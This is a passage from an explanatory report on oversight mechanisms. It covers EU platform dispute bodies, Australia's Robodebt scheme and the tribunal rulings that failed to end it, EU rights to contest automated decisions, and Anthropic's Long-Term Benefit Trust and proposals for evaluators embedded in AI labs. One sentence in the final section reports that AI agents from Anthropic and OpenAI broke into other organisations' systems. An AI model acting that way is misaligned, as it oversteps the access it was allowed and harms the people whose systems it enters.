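The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, created a different kind of appeal. Under Article 21, users can take a dispute with a platform to an independent out-of-court body. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine such bodies in eight countries. National regulators certify them for a limited period. In June 2026, for example, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, announced a five-year certification for Impress Dispute Resolutions in *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified* (2026).

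Users pay nothing or a nominal fee, and the platforms have to cover the costs, so a platform can't stop funding a body whose decisions it dislikes. But users choose the body, so one that often sides with them may attract more cases and earn more fees. Auditors have the opposite incentive, which is to please the company. Regulators could check for bias toward users by submitting the same test cases to several bodies and comparing the results.

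The Oversight Board's trust created one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, according to Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board*. The table compares the Centre with the Board, using figures from the Centre's *Transparency Report* (2026).

| | Oversight Board | Appeals Centre Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | The same three, plus TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest |
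| Source of its authority | Charter agreed with Meta | Certification under EU law |
| Who pays | Meta, by voluntary grants | Platforms, by legal duty |
| Which appeals it decides | Those it selects | Those within its scope |
| Are its decisions binding? | Yes, on individual posts | No |
| Decisions in one year | 65 (2024) | Over 10,200 (April 2025 to March 2026) |

The Oversight Board can give Meta orders, but its budget is insecure. Appeals Centre Europe is legally entitled to its fees, but platforms only have to engage with its decisions in good faith and may reject them.

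Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the roughly 2,900 decisions in which it could review the content. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Including these default decisions would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but the centre didn't judge whether the platform was right in those cases.

The centre sees only the disputes that people bring, so even the 59% is not an error rate. Three campaigning organisations supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed cases about content that platforms had left online. They were looking for hate speech that the platforms had missed, and the centre agreed with them 68% of the time.

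Default decisions are especially common when a platform has suspended an account. The centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. In the other cases, users can win a default decision and still be locked out of their accounts. The Oversight Board did not rule on account bans until June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says* (2026).

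Whether users benefit from winning a dispute depends on the platform. Platforms handled content as User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, recommended in about 65% of cases overall, but the rate was almost 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in how people see the system, but such a large difference between platforms is hard to explain by that alone.

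Appeals Centre Europe can't calculate a comparable figure because platforms don't consistently tell it how they responded to its decisions. The DSA requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions they implement. Regulators could check those reports by taking a random sample of decisions in users' favour and seeing whether the platform restored the post or account, or removed the harmful post.

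## Robodebt and the limits of appeals

Meta's reviewers granted 210 appeals over the removal of one cartoon, but the fault that kept removing it stayed in place. Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, failed in a similar way on a far larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and its members questioned the method behind the debts hundreds of times, but the government kept using it.

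### How averaging created false debts

Robodebt used a computer to apply a fixed rule, written by people, to hundreds of thousands of files. It did not use machine learning. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. The Department of Human Services divided the annual figure into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with what the person had reported.

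Suppose a student works full-time from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. From January to June she has no work, correctly reports no income, and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

1. The tax office reports that she earned A$26,000 that year (13 × A$2,000).
2. The system divides this by 26 and assumes she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.
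3. On A$1,000 a fortnight, her benefit would have been only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight.
4. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850. A 10% "recovery fee" raises it to A$6,435.

She owes nothing. The tax office had the right annual income and she had reported honestly, so better data would not have prevented the error. The rule was wrong for anyone whose income varied during the year, as it does for many people with casual work.

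The student could escape the debt by proving what she earned each fortnight. But the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and many people don't keep payslips that long. If she didn't reply, the government could deduct money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account.

Under the old system, a compliance officer reviewed the most suspicious cases by hand and often asked the employer for information. Kyrou (2024), a judge who headed the appeals tribunal, explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that Robodebt usually ran without that officer, so it had almost no first-degree oversight. Recipients had to find the mistakes themselves.

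In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The royal commission, in findings quoted by Beach, said the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would not change.

### 431 rulings that changed nothing

Anyone with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Between 2016 and 2022, its members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 first-tier decisions and accepted averaging in about 114, according to Kyrou. The department lost the argument in about 79% of these rulings, but there was only about one adverse ruling for every 1,000 people affected.

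In one of the clearest rulings, in March 2017, Professor Terry Carney found that averaging could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. Before deciding, he had put several legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submission skipped two of his questions and didn't discuss whether averaging was lawful.

The department's lawyers found no grounds for challenging this and other rulings against averaging. An agency that finds no legal error in a ruling should presumably follow it in similar cases. Instead, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning", according to the royal commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Its excuse was that some tribunal members still accepted averaging.

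This was possible because first-tier hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. A further appeal to the second tier would usually have led to a published ruling, but a person who had just won had no reason to appeal. The department could also appeal but had a strong reason not to. In May 2018, one internal recommendation was not to challenge a ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

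The next person with the same kind of debt therefore had to argue the case from the beginning. She couldn't cite Carney's decision because she didn't know about it, and the tribunal member hearing her case might not have known either. Australian government bodies have a duty to litigate fairly, and Kyrou says the department should have told the tribunal about the ruling when later cases came up. The head of the department had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account, but nobody told her about the ones against the department.

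### What finally stopped the scheme

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined Robodebt at almost the same time as Carney and reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law. The department, which had paused the system in January to make improvements, then resumed it. For more than two years, the public could read the Ombudsman's mistaken conclusion but not Carney's ruling. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation.

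The scheme ended only when people took the government to court. In Deanna Amato's 2019 case, the government accepted that it could not establish a debt solely by averaging tax data and consented to orders against it, according to BTW Media. The court therefore never ruled on the whole scheme after a contested trial. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, had also advised in September that parts of the averaging process broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November, and later cancelled the existing ones and promised refunds.

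Amato's case was more dangerous for the government than an adverse tribunal ruling because a court could have ruled publicly on the law that governed everyone's debts, while a tribunal member could cancel only the debt under review. The number of rulings mattered much less than whether anyone with power over the scheme had to act on them.

A class action also began in November 2019, and the government settled it in 2021 for about A$112 million. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later disclosed thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. Lawyers then reopened the case and used the documents to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

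In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of the first. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation and the rest is for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scandal has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to Garbutt-Young in the news agency AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

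Most claimants can choose either a fixed payment (A$1,000 or A$1,750) or an individual assessment, which may bring them much more. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

### Why appeals leave most errors in place

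An appeal can correct one decision without correcting the system that produced it. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions against people, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Only 3% of the people with wrong decisions appeal, perhaps because the others don't understand the letter or are afraid of the cost. If 80% of those 30 people win, appeals correct 24 of the 1,000 errors, or 2.4%, and leave 976.

Another 90 people appeal against correct decisions and lose. The agency has then lost 24 of 120 appeals, a reversal rate of 20%. The table compares it with a much worse agency with the same rate.

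| | Agency with 1,000 errors | Agency with 5,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions against people | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with wrong decisions who appeal | 30 (3%) | 30 (0.6%) |
| Of these, successful | 24 | 24 |
| Appeals against correct decisions, all unsuccessful | 90 | 90 |
| Reported reversal rate | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that remain | 976 | 4,976 |

The true error rates are 10% and 50%, but nobody could work out either one from the reversal rate. The share of errors corrected doesn't solve this, because calculating it requires already knowing how many errors there are. An agency that makes appealing harder might even look better, since it can easily present fewer reversals as a sign of accuracy.

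As with Meta's removals, estimating the error rate requires independent reviewers to recheck a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. For Robodebt, the reviewers would have had to get payslips or employers' records and recalculate each debt from what the person actually earned each fortnight.

Making appeals easier would help only up to a point. If ten times as many people with wrong decisions appealed and the same share won, the agency would still leave 760 of its 1,000 errors uncorrected. It could correct many more by finding out why the first 24 people had won. If they all won because of one faulty rule, and this rule caused 700 of the errors, the agency would find all 700 by searching its files for cases where the rule was used, whether or not the people affected had appealed.

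This search would have been fairly easy for Robodebt, because the department could have looked for debts based on averaging. An agency could commit in advance to running such a search whenever, say, three appeals succeed for the same reason, and to suspending the rule in the meantime. This is similar to Meta's circuit breaker for wrongly banked images, but an agency collecting debts should also have to refund the people who never complained.

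### A tribunal that can look for patterns

Australia replaced the old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal under a 2024 law. Kyrou, who described the bill before parliament passed it, says that it makes five changes to prevent another Robodebt:

- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases.
- A panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy, can decide important cases. Other members who aren't judges must normally take these decisions into account in similar cases.
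- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- It must publish decisions that the president considers legally significant or important for government policy.
- The law revives the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how agencies make decisions and can investigate systemic problems.

The Administrative Review Council lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. The council is now working again and has produced its *Social Security Issues Paper*, but a future government could cut its funding again. A body that embarrasses agencies may need a protected budget as much as legal powers.

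Kyrou is confident that the new tribunal would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney made his ruling. That seems plausible, but it depends largely on the president, who decides which cases go to the panel and which rulings are significant. Kyrou also concedes that a department could avoid a panel decision by settling the case on terms that suit the applicant, but says the president could still alert ministers and the council. An alert would expose the problem but not force the department to stop.

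The royal commission's recommendations would close some of these gaps. The commission recommended that agencies have a system for telling senior officials about important tribunal rulings, and that a public body have the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions publish their rules so that independent experts can examine them. Anyone who had seen the averaging rule could have worked out the student's false debt in a few minutes. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

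The tribunal could measure its success by how long the agency keeps using a method after the first ruling that rejects it. For Robodebt, 32 months passed between Carney's ruling and the government's decision to stop raising debts solely from averages. Outsiders could also read a random sample of unpublished decisions each year to check whether the president had overlooked a systemic problem.

### What people can demand in the EU

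Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have serious effects, such as refusing a loan. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, to express their view and "to contest the decision" (quoted in Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*). If a national law authorises the decision, as it might for a welfare agency, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

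Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made these rights more useful. Since the SCHUFA ruling of 2023, an agency whose credit score decides the outcome can't avoid them by pointing to the bank employee who signs the refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit check had used their personal data to reach its result, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

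The AI Act adds two rights. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act complain to the authority that supervises AI products. Article 86 lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer to explain it, if the decision relied on certain high-risk AI systems. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

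| | Who reviews the decision | With what evidence | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Someone acting for the organisation that made it | The organisation's records and the person's own account | To change that decision, if the organisation gives the reviewer real authority |
| AI Act, Article 85 | A public authority, which may look only at the system | The complaint and documents it can demand from companies | To order changes to the system or take it off the market, but not to decide the person's own case |
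| AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody | The deployer's explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | None, although the explanation may help in an appeal elsewhere |

None of these rights would clearly have stopped Robodebt. Australians already had something stronger than Article 22(3), because their tribunal was independent of the department. Article 85 comes closest to correcting a system, but the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and averaging was such a rule. The GDPR applies to simple software too, so a European victim of a similar scheme would do better to complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

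### Explanations and evidence

A person can understand a decision and still have no way to show that it is wrong. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions, from hiring to welfare, between 2012 and 2025. Among the 120 that had ended, people who had obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those without any succeeded in one of 11 (9%). Once access to evidence was taken into account, how well the organisation had explained its decision made almost no difference.

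These figures can't show that giving more people evidence would make 93% of them win. Lawyers often refuse cases they can't prove, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong. Stewart acknowledges this and calls the finding diagnostic rather than causal.

The data also have weaknesses of their own:

- With only 11 cases in the group without evidence, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 38%. Another of Stewart's tables counts 13 such cases.
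- One researcher classified every case. In borderline cases, he counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. But people who can do that usually have a stronger case anyway, so some of the link between access and success is built into the definition.
- Stewart says that six claims against online platforms failed despite full access to the algorithms, because US law shields platforms from liability for what users post. But the US Supreme Court decided one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on the law about aiding terrorism, before the claimants had reached the stage of obtaining Twitter's internal documents.

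The study is still a good reason to ask what evidence people get through an appeal, and so is the Robodebt class action. Its second settlement, reached after the royal commission had released documents that the claimants' lawyers had lacked, was almost five times as large as the first. A change of government and an additional legal claim may also have contributed.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant named Maria gets a score of 0.42 and is rejected. She enters her application again with a graduation year of 2011 instead of 1991, and the score rises to 0.71. She doesn't learn how the software works, but the employer has to explain why twenty years made such a difference. Huang and Grote similarly suggest allowing a limited number of queries. They warn that the usual explanation, in which the organisation chooses one change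 that would have altered the result, is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

Robodebt shows the difference. The department could truthfully have told the student that she would have owed nothing if she had earned A$2,600 or less that year, which would have made the debt look like the result of her income. If she could have tested the system herself, she might have moved all her earnings from the first half of the year to the second and found that the debt stayed the same. She would then have known that the system ignored the timing of her earnings, which the law required it to consider.

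### Discipline, inquiries and compensation

Appeals deal with decisions, so overseers who fail have to be dealt with separately, most directly through disciplinary proceedings. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times over Robodebt. It could do little to those who had already left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former officials, so that resigning would no longer protect them.

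The royal commission could force witnesses to answer and make documents public, which neither the tribunal nor the Ombudsman had managed to do. It also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. That investigation began only in April 2025. A deputy commissioner was put in charge because the Commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, which shows that anti-corruption bodies also need safeguards against their own conflicts.

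The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister responsible in 2015 and later became prime minister.

Neither of the two cases went to prosecutors, because the admissible evidence was not strong enough for a criminal conviction. Key admissions made during the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial. When an inquiry compels people to speak, the public learns more about what went wrong, but the answers may be useless for punishing anyone.

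Liability has a similar gap between compensation and punishment. The new claim in the class action was for *misfeasance in public office*, which requires that an official knew, or recklessly disregarded the risk, that an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm. The case settled before a court ruled on whether any official had committed misfeasance. Because the claimants sued the government as the officials' employer, taxpayers are paying the compensation. This is better for the victims, since few officials could pay A$475 million, but it gives an individual overseer little financial reason to be careful.

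In the EU, victims of AI errors may struggle to prove who was at fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

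The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers part of the gap. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can help by ordering disclosure of evidence or, in very complex cases, presuming a defect. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. It could help a patient injured by a defective diagnostic tool, but not a student with a false debt or an applicant who missed out on an interview. Claims against a careless overseer, or the agency that employed her, mostly fall under national law.

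### Blaming the person nearest the mistake

Suppose the department had added a junior reviewer who had to approve each debt before the letter went out. Her screen shows the student's annual income, the fortnightly average and the income the student reported, but no payslips. She has two minutes per file and can't change the averaging rule or contact an employer. She approves the debt, and years later an inquiry finds her name on the approval.

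Under the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the reviewer wouldn't be morally responsible for the error, because she lacked the information to recognise it and the power to correct its cause. Punishing her would leave the rule in place for the next reviewer. Worse, the department could cite her approval as proof that a human had made the decision, which would weaken the student's claim to protection against fully automated decisions.

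More senior people have fewer excuses, because they can change how others work. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read a key ruling on averaging (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person. Most of the staff presumably had other jobs, but a small team could have sorted the rulings by subject and counted how often the department lost over averaging. Someone had to make sure that the important rulings reached the people who could stop the scheme.

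When a reviewer approves a false debt, her employer can test whether she or her working conditions caused the mistake. It could give the same files, with the same screen and time limit, to several other competent reviewers who don't know about the earlier decision. If most of them also approve the debt, replacing the first reviewer will achieve little. If nearly all of them notice the error, she may need training. If she noticed it but said nothing, the employer should find out what she was afraid of.

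Junior reviewers should still have some responsibility, in proportion to their power. A reviewer can't rewrite the rule, but if she notices that dozens of students have debts for months in which they say they had no work, she can report the pattern. The royal commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it. If the employer records each report and names the manager who must answer it, a later inquiry can see who knew about the problem and who had the power to stop it.

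## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside evaluators inside AI companies

The people who direct the development of the most advanced AI answer first to their company's board, and in most companies the board answers to stockholders, who usually want growth. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to change this by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no part of the company, the power to elect most of its directors.

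### From a share to a decision

Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a Delaware legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) argues that this permission is not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. The company therefore created a class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. The stock earns the trustees nothing, but it lets them elect and remove some of the directors. The number they could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

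The trustees don't run the company. Suppose the managers want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees have no published power to veto the release, and they can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to go through the board:

1. The trustees find out about the plan.
2. They advise the board and the managers against it.
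3. If nobody listens, they replace directors they have elected.
4. The new directors win a majority on the seven-member board.
5. The board delays the release or replaces the chief executive.

This could easily take longer than the release. Anthropic expects the trustees to deal with long-range matters rather than intervene in everyday decisions. For example, they would make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to check future models for catastrophic risks. The trust's design suits that job much better than it suits an emergency.

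### Three seats or four

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The trust now holds a single Class T share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a weaker majority, in which the trust elects three directors by itself and other stockholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics rewrites other outlets' reports, so it is not the best source for this detail, but the two accounts are compatible. The difference matters a lot because if the seventh director sided with the managers over the dangerous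 model, the trust could replace the three directors it elects and still lose by four votes to three.

The founders have a say on that committee through Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, who is a member according to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls most of the board seats, so an executive may sit on the committee even though the committee can limit the trust's power.

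The consent rule could also help the trust. If neither the trustees nor the founders can remove the seventh director on their own, she may be the most independent person on the board.

The listing also increased the founders' power. The seven founders own Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the founders decides how to cast that vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can outvote all other stockholders combined. A conflict with the founders would now be a harder test for the trust than one with an impatient investor, the obvious threat in 2023.

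### The trustees and their competence

The trust is meant to have five members. It had four after Christopher Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*.

| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | Joined after 2023, still serving |
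| Ben Bernanke | Economist, former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist, former dean of science at Harvard | Since October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
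| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | From 2023; left before July 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety | From 2023; left before July 2026 |

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks. The trustees have had impressive careers, but that doesn't establish how well they can oversee an AI company. The job also requires unusual skills, because a trustee has to choose good directors and notice when they are failing. Bernanke's experience running a central bank through a financial crisis may be more useful for that than a degree in computer science.

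Still, the company lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, and unlike Christiano, none of the four current members made a career in it. Stubbs comes closest, having written about how AI can make research hard to reproduce. The trustees therefore need others to tell them whether a model is dangerous, and Anthropic's own employees know its models best.

The board has its own safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. When the trust appointed Narasimhan, Anthropic noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant to deciding when a risky product is ready. But a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas Narasimhan's committee may have to block a release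 itself.

A planted-error test could work for trustees too. Someone independent could give them papers from an old release decision that mention a known safety problem in an appendix but not in the summary, and see who asks about it.

### One-year terms and a trustee who joined the company

Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees themselves. Anthropic has since added that they do so "in consultation with the company". Terms are renewable, and Shah has served for more than three years, so the other trustees must have renewed his term several times.

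A group that chooses its own members can entrench itself. If a simple majority is enough, three like-minded trustees out of five could decide every appointment indefinitely. So far, the trust has had nearly the opposite problem, rapid turnover. Only Shah remains from the founding five, and Bernanke and Stubbs had each served for less than five months when the company listed. Laux expected fixed terms to make overseers more independent but less experienced, and the trust has certainly lost experience.

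The Trust's independence is harder to judge. Its trustees only consult the company about appointments, which makes them more independent than an auditor who must be rehired every year. They hold no equity and are paid only for their time. But the consultation could be a formality or close to a veto. The trustees could settle this by disclosing how often they have appointed someone the company advised against.

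The company can also pay a trustee after she leaves the trust. In August 2026, after about seven months as a trustee, Cuéllar gave up his seat to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. He now reports to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing public suggests that he was lenient as a trustee. But the remaining trustees now know that the company sometimes hires its overseers, and a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid antagonizing people there.

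Brundage and colleagues proposed a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and their auditors. The same rule would make sense for Anthropic's trustees. If they had to wait two years before joining the company, some good candidates might refuse the role, but those who accepted would have much less to gain from pleasing it.

### What the trustees see and who can challenge them

The trustees have a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Anthropic's 2023 account does not list these actions, so it isn't clear whether they include releasing a powerful model. The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on critical decisions, which presumably tells them more than the notices do. But advisers usually learn about a problem only if somebody asks for their advice. The trustees' access to information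 would depend less on the managers' goodwill if they had a right to read safety reports and speak to staff in private.

The trust has no outside appeals body. Anthropic set it up as a *purpose trust*, which serves an aim instead of named beneficiaries, so a member of the public can't sue as a beneficiary even though the aim is to benefit humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Being harmed by a Claude model doesn't give someone the right to enforce it.

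This weakens the trust's legitimacy more than its effectiveness. The trustees may choose excellent directors, but the people they act for did not appoint the trustees and can't remove them. Anthropic's account also doesn't describe any way to dismiss a trustee mid-term. Because terms last only one year, that gap is small as long as the other trustees are willing to replace a bad colleague when the term ends.

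### How stockholders can undo the trust

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. Most changes need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. But a "failsafe" lets a supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The size of the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power.

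An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argues that the trust could fail its purpose if stockholders can overrule the trustees whenever they really want to, because the trustees could then do only what stockholders will tolerate. The essay also complained that Anthropic had not published the details, including the size of the required supermajority. Fortune (2026) describes an academic paper that argues Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but singles out investors' ability to end the trust as a concern.

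The founders' new share may change this risk. If the failsafe still works as it did in 2023 and the Class F share counts towards it, investors can't reach any supermajority without the founders. The founders would need about a third of everyone else's votes to reach two thirds, and about 70% of them to reach 85%. The trust would then be quite safe from investors, and fairly safe from the founders unless many investors agreed with them. The trustees would probably most need protection when there was that agreement, because a decision to hold back a profitable model could annoy both groups.

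Some critics have the opposite worry, that ordinary investors have too little influence. Public stockholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so they can't easily replace managers who run the company badly. Anthropic accepts this and warns investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

### When safety becomes expensive

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in the Head Topics article that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. It could be very costly, because Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing power, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $17 billion and made an operating loss. But it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so a delay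 of a few months would not bankrupt it. The directors would still have to explain the delay to people who had just bought $81 billion of its shares.

Pressure from investors and staff can overturn a board's decision, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The company's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned against the decision. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel at the time, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

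He had a point, because a sudden dismissal is less likely at a company whose directors must consider stockholders' interests as well as the public's, and whose trustees exert influence by electing directors. But this only makes a confrontation rarer. If the trustees did force one, Anthropic's staff and investors would have the same reasons to resist as OpenAI's did, and nothing in the share structure stops employees from threatening to leave.

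### OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, a Safety and Security Committee at the non-profit that controls the company can demand extra safeguards or halt the release of a model. Anthropic's trustees would need several steps to do the same. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so his technical competence is easier to establish than that of most of Anthropic's trustees.

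The committee's independence is more doubtful. Its members are directors of the non-profit, and at the time of the agreement, all the non-profit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. But OpenAI needs public officials to agree to any change in the arrangement, whereas Anthropic's failsafe requires only stockholders' agreement. An academic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should its structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

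### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Trustees and directors get most of their information from the company itself. In September 2026, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside their laboratories. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

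An evaluator who tests a finished model from outside the company can discover that it is dangerous. One who works inside could also notice that staff have skipped a safety test or that a manager has changed the pass mark. Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants in this respect, but those inspectors work for the regulator. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's promise has only the rights in her contract.

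| | Weak arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluators | The company | A regulator or another body with no stake in the company |
| What they can see | Models and documents that the company selects | Any model, log or meeting, including work on unreleased models |
| How long they stay | As long as the company likes | A fixed term, followed by a new team |
| What they can publish | Whatever the company approves | All their findings, apart from narrow security redactions |
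| Who can send them away | The company, at any time | An outside body, for stated reasons |

The right to publish and protection from dismissal matter most, because the others do little without them. An evaluator who has complete access but can't tell anyone outside the company what she found can only advise the company. If the company can end her contract, she may get to publish only one critical report, even if her right to publish is strong.

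Even well-protected evaluators could grow too close to the company's staff after a few years, as nuclear inspectors can, so they would also need to rotate.

### The White House accord

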